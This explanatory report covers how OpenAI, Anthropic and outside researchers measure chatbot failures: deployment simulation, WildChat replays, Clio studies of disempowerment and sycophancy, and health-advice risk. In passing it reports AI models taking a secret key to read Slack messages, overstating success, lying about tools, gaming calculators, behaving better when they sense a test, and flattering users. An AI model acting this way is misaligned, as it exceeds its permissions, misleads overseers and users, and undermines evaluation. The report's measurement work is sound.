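These forecasts can't reasonably be compared with the measured rates for GPT-5.4. If they could, harassment would have dropped to about a seventh of its former level, from 63.4 to 8.6, and bad mental-health replies would have become roughly four times as common, from 5.2 to about 20. New definitions or graders could easily explain such large changes in opposite directions. OpenAI had altered its simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened. The forecasts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can reasonably be compared with each other, since both come from the same simulation, but not with the June paper.

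The forecasts also describe what the model writes, which is not always what the user sees. ChatGPT has separate safeguards that can block a reply, including one intended to stop graphic erotica from reaching users, so fewer people may receive disallowed sexual content than the forecast implies.

The August update gave free users a new default model and replaced the fast GPT-5.5 model for everyone. OpenAI tested the new models on difficult conversations, so the results don't give a rate for everyday use. One of the models, an updated Sol, did worse than its predecessor on the self-harm test. OpenAI says trials with real users had shown no increase in bad replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. This finding is relevant to far more people than the Thinking rates, but OpenAI gives no numbers, so readers can't tell whether the trials were large enough to detect an increase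 in such rare replies.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives no ChatGPT rates in its chapters on safety and alignment. It forecasts failures only for OpenAI employees' use of Codex. In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. "Serious" means something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. In one case, while investigating duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Milder problems, such as overstating confidence or success, occurred in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol.

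Those percentages are a poor guide to ordinary chats, because a coding agent can take many actions in a single task and has far more opportunities to go wrong. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. If Astra behaves better when its reasoning shows this awareness, the forecast is too low. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model showed it, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

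OpenAI publishes new cards every few weeks. Its *Deployment safety* page already lists an October update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra.

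## Whether public logs can predict rates in current products

Outside researchers can't read ChatGPT's traffic, but they can download WildChat and pay to send its messages to most current models. If a current model fails on those old messages about as often as it does with its own users, anyone could estimate its everyday failure rates without waiting for a system card. OpenAI has tested this using deployment simulation, the forecasting method whose accuracy it checked by measuring rates in ChatGPT.

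### How deployment simulation works

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 and wants to know how often the new model will mislead people. The procedure is:

1. Pick a user message at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2.
2. Keep the conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
3. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
4. Have a grader check the reply for each type of failure.
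5. Do this for a large number of conversations. The share of new replies that fail is the forecast.
6. After the release, run the same grader on GPT-5.4's real conversations and compare the two rates.

If a user has sent three messages about a spreadsheet problem, GPT-5.4 receives all three, along with GPT-5.2's earlier answers, and writes only the next reply. The simulation can't show how the user would have responded to that reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but doing so didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

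Real conversations also make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from standard tests.

### Accuracy on OpenAI's own traffic

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies would be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. This table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

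| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling in lies about tools almost exactly, but its forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Its error on emotional reliance was smaller but probably matters more to users, because the forecast was slightly below the old model's rate and the real rate was three times as high.

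The method was better at predicting whether a rate would go up or down. Over three releases, rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions, and the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%). OpenAI's usual tests, which use challenging prompts, correctly predicted 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation correctly predicted 20 out of 27 and the usual tests 16.

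Before looking at GPT-5.4's real rates, Williams and colleagues also publicly registered a harder test. They would compare the simulation with the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

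The simulation was much more accurate than assuming no change for lying about tools, but much less accurate for fabricated facts, and the two differences were almost exactly equal in size. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. It may therefore be more useful for categories with large changes, but nobody knows before a release which ones those will be.

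The researchers revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, but before looking at its real rates. They also found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. Even with that mistake, the simulation's advantage was not statistically significant.

To find out where the errors came from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies to messages from its own past conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the rates measured in those conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so these errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, such as how the model's tools behaved, and less from changes in what users asked. Without the technical differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

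OpenAI has since improved the simulation. Its GPT-5.6 system card reports a median error of 1.2 times when GPT-5.5 answered messages from its own conversations. This measures how well the simulation reproduces a model already in use, so it doesn't measure how accurately the simulation forecasts a new one.

### Replaying WildChat

To test a method that outsiders could use, Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, and removed the last reply from each. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new replies, graded them, and compared the results with each model's measured rates in ChatGPT. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations.

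That is surprisingly close, given how unusual WildChat's users seem to be. WildChat's original replies were flagged 17 to 60 times as often as GPT-5.4's in ChatGPT, but the typical gap was less than threefold when both sides used the same model and the same grader. So most of the original gap probably comes from newer models and a different definition of harm, rather than from differences between the users. Sexual content could be an exception, because it made up most of WildChat's flags and the 2.44 figure is an average over all the categories.

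The replay was much less reliable for comparing models. When the researchers used it to predict which of two models would do better in a category, it was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models by adding o3 and GPT-5. The correlation between the WildChat rates and the ChatGPT rates was 0.65. Williams and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.91 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic, though for a different set of models. About 95% of the WildChat predictions were within roughly a factor of ten of the real rate. If a replay gave a rate of 10 per 100,000, the real rate would most likely be between 1 and 100 per 100,000. Predictions this accurate are good enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to show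 whether a product got somewhat safer last year.

The correlation of 0.65 is also easier to achieve than it looks, because some failures are thousands of times as common as others. A method that only captured which types are usually common or rare would do fairly well. Ranking the models within a single category is a better test of the replay. Sheahan and Carroll did this for 18 categories and found an average rank correlation of 0.57, so the replay picks up some real differences between models.

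Outsiders also usually can't see the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's grader reads. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misleading replies from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty grew most, to about three times its previous size. It is hard to tell from a confident answer alone that a model is hiding its doubts.

### Tools, long tasks and old conversations

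The replay was least accurate for six types of failure that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out a task in many steps. These are misrepresented work, claimed background work, fabricated facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealed uncertainty. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other categories.

The figure of 37 is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times across all eight categories of misleading reply, since those eight include the six that were predicted so badly. The two numbers must have been calculated differently, and a few very large errors may account for much of the 37. The six categories include the most common failures that OpenAI has measured in ChatGPT, so the replay is least accurate for the problems everyday users are most likely to encounter.

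WildChat's conversations offer few opportunities for such failures. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, which gives a model no search results to misreport. The conversations were also two to three years old at the time of the test, and people now give chatbots longer tasks that involve more tools.

OpenAI has partly solved this problem for its own coding agents by using a second language model to generate plausible tool results. Williams and colleagues gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to online services. When a judge tried to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, it chose the simulated one only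 11.6% of the time. In a later simulation of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported 42.6%. WildChat doesn't include files or records of tool results, so an outside researcher would have little to give such a simulator.

An outsider's errors for ordinary conversations could also be larger than OpenAI's. Sheahan and Carroll ran the WildChat messages through the same safety systems as real ChatGPT traffic. Most other researchers would have to use the API, which provides the model without ChatGPT's instructions and safeguards.

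### Comparing models from four laboratories

Because WildChat is public, researchers can give the same messages to models from competing companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories, including OpenAI. They used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check each reply for any behaviour it judged misaligned, rather than for OpenAI's categories, because companies have different rules about what a chatbot may write. They then ranked the models by how often it flagged their replies.

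An OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models, whose policies and safety training are similar to its own. Sheahan and Carroll raise this concern, which they describe as the judge "marking its own homework". When they repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could easily have the same bias, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

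The ranking has some outside support. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that holds invented conversations with a model to draw out serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models, although Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some models' names from their release dates. A strong bias towards OpenAI would probably have caused more disagreement.

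Model rankings from ordinary chats and from deliberately high-stakes tests agree surprisingly well. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations but don't know which is right. WildChat results may reflect a general tendency to behave safely that carries over to serious situations, or common failures such as invented facts and excessive compliance may largely determine Petri's overall scores too. Either way, agreement between two rankings doesn't show how often any of the models fails in daily use. That would require production rates for the other companies' models, which OpenAI doesn't have.

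### Old messages are useful, old replies are not

A replay keeps what WildChat's users wrote but replaces the original reply with a new one to be tested. In a separate experiment, new replies failed much less often than the originals. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, took 2,000 WildChat conversations of one message and one reply, and had four newer models answer the same messages (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). They counted a reply as a failure if it failed the user in any way, for example by giving a confident wrong answer or misunderstanding the request. The original replies failed 41.7% of the time and the new ones less than 10%.

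The users' messages were identical, so a change in users can't explain the drop. The size of the drop is less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 made the final judgements, using notes on each conversation from itself, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three were among the four models being judged, and they may have overlooked mistakes of the kind they make. Potts and Sudhof measured the quality of replies in general, so their figures are not rates of harm.

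The old rates can't all be updated by the same factor, because different problems changed in different ways. Replies that drifted off topic fell from 3.7% to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while replies that gave users more than they had asked for rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. Some failures are new. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so it could not be found in WildChat's original replies. When GPT-5.1 answered WildChat's messages, it showed this behavior at a rate similar to that in ChatGPT.

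Someone who wants to know how a current chatbot behaves can reasonably start from WildChat's messages if a current model writes the replies and an error of up to about ten times is acceptable. The evidence for even that accuracy comes from one company, which tested its own products with its own graders. WildChat's users were also talking to OpenAI models, and Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether these messages would predict other companies' rates equally well. They encourage other laboratories to run the same comparison, which would require publishing only the size of the errors and no private conversations.

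## Anthropic's privacy-preserving studies of Claude conversations

Anthropic has also counted failures in real conversations with Claude. Two large studies appeared in 2026, one on conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and one on flattery in personal advice. Both used Clio, a tool that lets researchers count what happens in conversations without reading them.

### How Clio works

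Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process in which AI models do nearly all the reading:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. A second model converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and a standard algorithm groups answers whose numbers are close together.
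3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the descriptions, and Clio removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Claude arranges the groups under broader headings for researchers to browse.

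For instance, one WildChat user asked for a caption for a video about small businesses and video marketing. Claude summarised this as a request for a social media caption, and Clio put it in a group of similar requests. A researcher would see the group's title and size but not the user's message.

Running Clio cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations in 2024, so Anthropic can afford to analyse millions. To measure a rate, researchers have Claude answer a question about each conversation by choosing from fixed answers, such as "none, mild, moderate or severe", and count the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) recommends this over comparing the sizes of the groups Clio sorts conversations into, because two runs on the same conversations produce different groups.

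Because of these privacy protections, outsiders can't read a conversation to check whether Claude judged it correctly. Anthropic's researchers usually can't either, unless users have sent them the conversation as feedback. Clio is also poor at finding very rare events because it discards small groups, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it can't prove that a behaviour never happens.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy. They had Claude invent about 19,500 conversations on known topics, and Clio assigned 94% to the right category. For invented conversations on harmful topics, the figure was 84%. Reviewers who read 200 real conversations found 96% of Claude's summaries accurate. But these tests were about topics, and Anthropic cautions that the 2024 paper did not validate Clio for questions about how Claude behaved or how users felt. The paper's accuracy figures therefore don't support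 answers to such questions, and each study of Claude's behaviour needs its own check.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could leave people "disempowered", by which they mean less able to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values and act accordingly. Anthropic illustrates the three types with a user who is going through a bad patch with a partner and asks whether the partner is being manipulative:

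- **Reality distortion:** Claude says yes without question, and the user's picture of the relationship becomes less accurate.
- **Value judgement distortion:** Claude tells the user to put self-protection before communication, although the user may care more about communication.
- **Action distortion:** Claude drafts a confrontational message, which the user sends as written and may later regret.

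Claude rated each type separately as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table gives the approximate share of conversations at each level.

| Type | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The potential for reality distortion was moderate or severe in 7,200 conversations, for value judgement distortion in 7,883 and for action distortion in 13,172. Some conversations had more than one type, so between 0.9% and 1.9% of all conversations had at least one.

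Reality distortion is mild when, for example, Claude fails to correct a mistaken statistic, and severe when it confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information. Faulty code, wrong calculations and role-play that the user knows to be fiction don't count.

The other two scales depend much more on the user. Value judgement distortion is severe when the user systematically hands moral judgements to Claude, and action distortion is severe when the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. A person could reach the severe level on either scale while getting sensible advice every time. The reality distortion figures are therefore the most relevant of the three to how often chatbots give harmful answers.

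Even those can't be compared with OpenAI's rate for replies that reinforce delusional beliefs, because OpenAI counted replies instead of conversations and used a different definition.

### How far to trust the ratings

The sample consisted of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025, about 62% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that had little to do with the subject, such as purely technical help, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. That left 110,233 conversations (7.35%) for a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate. The rates are still shares of the whole sample.

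To see what the Haiku filter missed, Sharma and colleagues ran both Haiku and Opus on 5,000 conversations that users had sent as feedback. Haiku removed 11.7% of the conversations in which Opus found moderate or severe potential for distortion. If it missed the same share in the main sample, the true counts would be about 13% higher.

The ratings are less certain. One person rated 50 English conversations on seven scales covering the three types of distortion and four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to Claude. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. A one-level error matters because moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe. If Opus rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe total. Fifty conversations are far too few to rule that out, especially since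 the researchers included extra severe cases. With only one human rater, we also can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

One risk factor was treating Claude as an authority, for example by calling it "Master", but Opus also mistakenly flagged conversations in which users made Claude call *them* "Master". The flagged cases included computer code with comments such as "Problem solved, my master". Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture rather than a precise measurement.

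I think that "fewer than one in a thousand" fairly describes Opus's results for each severe type, and that the difference between one in 1,300 and one in 2,100 is too small to rely on.

### Potential harm and actual harm

All these figures describe potential harm, which Sharma and colleagues rated because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or does afterwards. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

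The researchers found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. In 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600, users regretted something they had done. Typically, they had sent a partner, an ex or a relative something Claude wrote, then told Claude things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no signs that any user had adopted values that weren't their own.

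Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to tell it. That is plausible, but false positives could also make the rates too high. The researchers tuned this part of the grading on only a handful of known cases. If Opus wrongly flagged regret in 2% of the 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion, those errors would account for nearly the whole figure. A user may also regret sending a well-written break-up message because the break-up itself was a mistake.

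The users asked Claude "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and usually accepted the answer. Anthropic acknowledges that they were handing over their judgement voluntarily, and says Claude's failure was going along with this instead of steering them back to their own views. Sharma and colleagues add that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, since patients, for example, reasonably defer to doctors.

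This answer works well for beliefs, since people who seek validation presumably still want the truth. It works less well for actions. Someone who asks for a text message to send to a girlfriend and gets one has received what they wanted, and many people would not call that harmful. Counting every case of action distortion as harm would therefore exaggerate the problem.

### Personal topics

Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential, at roughly 8%, followed by society and culture and by health, at about 5% each. (The chart in Anthropic's summary shows a rate nearer 9.5% for relationships.) The rate was close to zero for software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations.

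Few users therefore face the average rate over all conversations. A programmer who uses Claude only for code will almost never encounter this kind of problem, while someone who mostly discusses a troubled marriage could encounter it in about one conversation in twelve. The rate was also higher among users who seemed vulnerable, attached to Claude or dependent on it. Opus classified about one conversation in 300 as involving a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

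### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so to look further back, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June, but stayed below 10%.

Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before the increase. The rate climbed over several months instead of jumping at their release, which suggests that the new models were not the whole cause. Personal topics also became more common, but this explains only part of the rise, because the rate went up within those topics too.

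The researchers suggest several other causes. People may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also have produced the rise indirectly, because if Claude writes broken code less often, fewer programmers click thumbs-down and personal conversations make up more of the rated sample. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Few conversations get a rating, so the trend may not hold for Claude's users in general.

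### Why approval is a poor guide

In the same rated conversations, users gave above-average approval to moderate and severe cases of all three types of distortion. Approval fell below average when users showed regret about an action or a value judgement, but stayed above average when users had acted on a false belief, which most of them still held.

A rating covers the whole conversation, so a user may have liked something other than the distortion. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a franker answer. Still, users didn't give these conversations lower ratings, which suggests they didn't clearly dislike the replies.

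This also weakens some of the reassurance from an earlier Clio study of emotional conversations, which began with about 4.5 million chats. Anthropic found that users' mood typically became more positive as they talked, and suggested that Claude was not reinforcing negative patterns. But users may well also sound happier after Claude confirms a delusion.

Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a program that scores replies by how likely people are to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues tested whether this could encourage distortion. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out bad replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as good as the average answer. So this model did not reward distortion as strongly as users' ratings might suggest, but it did not reliably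 discourage it either.

### Flattery in personal advice

Sycophancy is easier to recognise as a failure of the chatbot. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, which filtering for unique users reduced to about 639,000. A classifier then picked out 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as "Should I take this job?", and excluded requests for general information.

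Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded these conversations on whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. A response would fail if it agreed that someone's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side of the story, or if it approved a plan to quit a job tomorrow without another one lined up.

Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones. Of all 639,000 conversations, about one in 190 contained sycophantic guidance. That figure excludes flattery Claude may have given people who weren't asking for guidance, for example about their poems.

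These rates are much higher than those for severe reality distortion, mainly because they count milder behavior and cover only people seeking advice. Excessive agreement about a job offer, for example, may do no harm. But the grader checked for flattery, not mistakes, so it would have passed a frank answer that gave the wrong dose of medicine. Health was the largest topic, at 27%, and some users asked about doses or the care of infants.

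Users challenged Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Across all topics, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of the others. Anthropic suggests that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard for Claude to stay neutral under pressure. The grading may also explain part of the difference, because it counts failing to hold a position as sycophancy, and Claude can only fail in that way when a user challenges it. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since rates of 18% and 9% should give an overall rate of a little over 10%, not the reported 9%.

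Anthropic used the patterns it found to write artificial relationship conversations for training its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. To test the new models, researchers gave them real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic and had them continue as if the earlier replies were their own. The test is hard because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and both new models also did better on guidance in general.

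In one case, a user asked whether their text messages seemed clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages were not clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

The improvement is probably real, but it doesn't mean that the everyday rate fell from 25% to 12.5%, because the test used conversations that had already gone wrong. Those conversations were also chosen for older models' failures, so a new model might do better on them even if it failed as often as they did on others. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the change came from the new training data, because much else changed between the models. A fresh random sample of conversations with Opus 4.7, graded the same way, would give the everyday rate.

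### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has an interest in how these studies turn out, and Claude models graded Claude's own conversations in both. But two of the four researchers on the disempowerment study work outside the company, and Sharma and colleagues presented it at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. A rising rate of potential harm is also an unfavorable result for Anthropic to publish, though none of this shows whether the ratings were right.

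In a 2026 trial, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, design their own studies with Clio, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, 2026). Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that would help people misuse Claude, but the groups were otherwise free to publish unflattering results.

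The researchers received totals and group descriptions but not the conversations themselves. They could test their questions on WildChat, where they could check Claude's answers against the text, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's own traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that bad wording had made the model's answers inaccurate.

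The trial also led Anthropic to publish advice about Clio. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial. The instructions for describing groups of conversations also favour clear descriptions of harm, so Clio may label ordinary legal help "uncredentialed legal advice". The severity ratings in the disempowerment study avoid the first problem because they included "none" as an option. The study's finding that flattery was the most common way of distorting beliefs is less secure because it comes from group descriptions.

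None of the three groups set out to measure harmful answers. The Stanford study, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), examined how people work with Claude and where they have difficulty. It reports that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations, for breaking its usage policies, before sharing the data. This filtering hardly matters for a study of collaboration, but it could remove most cases of a harm that occurs in one conversation in a thousand.

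Anthropic keeps the conversations hidden to protect users' privacy, and a team at Imperial College London failed to identify any users from the data that Anthropic released. However, in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) defeated the protections on a local copy of Clio by planting conversations, and they argue that the Imperial audit did not rule out such an attack.

Sharma and colleagues have published their full instructions to Claude, so outsiders can at least test the grading. They can run the instructions on public conversations, have several people read the same conversations, and measure how often Claude's severe ratings are right.

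## Harm that depends on the user's situation: health, distress and companion chats

A ChatGPT user in India asked how to tone their muscles, and ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises, which work several muscles at once. This advice would suit most healthy adults. But the user had mentioned in an earlier conversation that they'd had surgery on their small intestine, and heavy lifting after such surgery can cause a hernia or internal tearing.

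Nothing in the reply was sexual, violent or abusive, so a toxicity detector would have had nothing to flag. The reply was dangerous because of the user's surgery, and these detectors score only the text. A reply can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. When another user asked about chest pain during exertion, ChatGPT listed only harmless causes and omitted the warning signs of heart trouble. A grader that reads the whole conversation might catch that omission, but it could not take the first user's surgery into account unless it also had the earlier conversation.

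In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) found both examples in real conversations. Their study covers wrong medical advice, which OpenAI's published rates leave out.

### Health advice in four countries

Between December 2025 and February 2026, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants downloaded their complete ChatGPT histories with OpenAI's export feature. A program on their computers removed names, email addresses and other personal details before they uploaded the files. Participants gave their age and gender, and received payment in line with the local minimum wage.

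The histories contained 202,590 conversations, some from as early as December 2022. Participants handed over their full histories, so they could not pick out the funniest or most shocking replies, as people do when they share links. People with very private histories may still have declined to take part.

The researchers grouped the conversations by topic and had GPT-4o-mini label the purpose of each exchange in the health-related groups. This left 15,555 health conversations, 7.7% of the total, from 754 people.

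Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged each of ChatGPT's replies in these conversations, with the five preceding exchanges as context. It rated how likely the reply was to cause harm, how severe the harm could be, and how good the reply's warnings and other safeguards were. It used these ratings to give each reply an overall safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Each conversation received the score of its lowest-scoring reply, and the researchers called it high-risk if that score was 3 or lower.

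| Country | People with health conversations | Health conversations | High-risk conversations | People with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 324 | 6,343 | 21.5% | 58.3% |
| Brazil | 164 | 4,657 | 22.3% | 58.5% |
| Nigeria | 159 | 2,976 | 20.6% | 51.6% |
| Pakistan | 107 | 1,579 | 26.3% | 61.7% |

Across the four countries, about 22% of health conversations were high-risk, which is about 1.7% of all donated conversations. The most common score was 7 and the median in every country was 6, so Gemini rated most of the conversations safe throughout.

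The figures in the last column of the table, which look much worse, cover everything a person had asked about health in a history of up to three years. They leave out people who had never asked ChatGPT about health. With those people included, about 35% of the 1,252 participants had at least one high-risk health conversation.

The rate of high-risk conversations depended heavily on the type of question. It was 40% to 48% for questions about an existing condition, medication or ongoing care, 33% to 40% for questions about symptoms, and 8% to 12% for general health information, such as how a medicine works. So the people who most needed a correct answer were the most likely to get a reply that Gemini rated unsafe.

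### What "high-risk" means

No clinician checked these ratings. One of the two researchers read 400 of the conversations, 100 from each country, and identified a specific fault in each of the 128 that Gemini had rated high-risk. This is some evidence that the ratings weren't arbitrary. But someone looking for a fault in a medical answer will usually find one, and a doctor might have considered some of these trivial.

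Incorrect or harmful advice appeared in 61 of the 128 conversations, and some of it could have done serious damage. In one conversation, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease. In another, it suggested diet and exercise to someone whose severe anaemia needed urgent treatment, an answer the researcher classed as an unsafe diagnosis.

In 50 of the 128 conversations, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or answered a question beyond its competence. A missing referral could be disastrous for someone with a medical emergency but would make little difference to someone who already had an appointment. Many conversations had several faults, and the researchers don't report how many lacked only a referral.

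The scoring rules also make replies on some topics more likely to be flagged. Gemini must give an overall score of 2 or 3 if the harm could put someone in hospital, even if this is unlikely. Good safeguards can then raise the score by a point. A reply about a heart condition could therefore be rated high-risk mainly because heart conditions are dangerous. This probably explains part of the gap between questions about existing conditions and general ones, though ChatGPT may also have answered the first kind worse.

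The cut-off matters less. The researchers counted a score of 3, "somewhat unsafe", as unsafe, but counting only scores of 1 and 2 would still class at least 14% of health conversations as unsafe. Between 4.4% and 6.0% got the lowest score, which means a severe risk of serious harm.

Rating each conversation by its worst reply has a larger effect. If each reply independently had a 3% chance of being high-risk, a conversation with ten replies would have a 26% chance of containing at least one high-risk reply. Longer conversations are therefore more likely to count as high-risk, and the rate of one in five can't be compared with OpenAI's rates per reply.

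Conversation length could also help explain why newer models generally had higher high-risk rates. The rate rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, for example from 6.2% to 34.6% in Brazil. GPT-5.2 had lower rates in India and Nigeria, but the study had few conversations with it. The topics people asked about don't explain the rise. Among people who had used both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate also rose, from 19.0% with GPT-5 to 27.8% with GPT-5.1.

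Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may refuse less often and keep people talking longer. They conclude only that the risk did not fall as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT. A rate per reply would show how much of the rise came from longer conversations.

In about one in five of the study's health conversations, a language model rated at least one reply as having risks that outweighed its protections. The study did not follow what happened to the users, so it does not measure how often they were injured. Its participants were paid online workers, mostly young men in India and Pakistan, and the researchers warn against treating the rates as national estimates.

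### What changes when earlier conversations count

The researchers built a profile of each participant to find dangers like the one to the user who had had surgery. GPT-5-mini read the user's messages and noted lasting facts relevant to health, such as chronic illnesses, state of mind, family circumstances and money problems. Gemini then rescored the replies, given everything the user had revealed in earlier conversations.

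This was possible for 5,657 conversations from 427 people. The high-risk share rose from 29.3% to 44.9%, and it rose by 13 to 17 percentage points in each of the four countries. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk became high-risk, while fewer than a tenth of the high-risk ones became low-risk.

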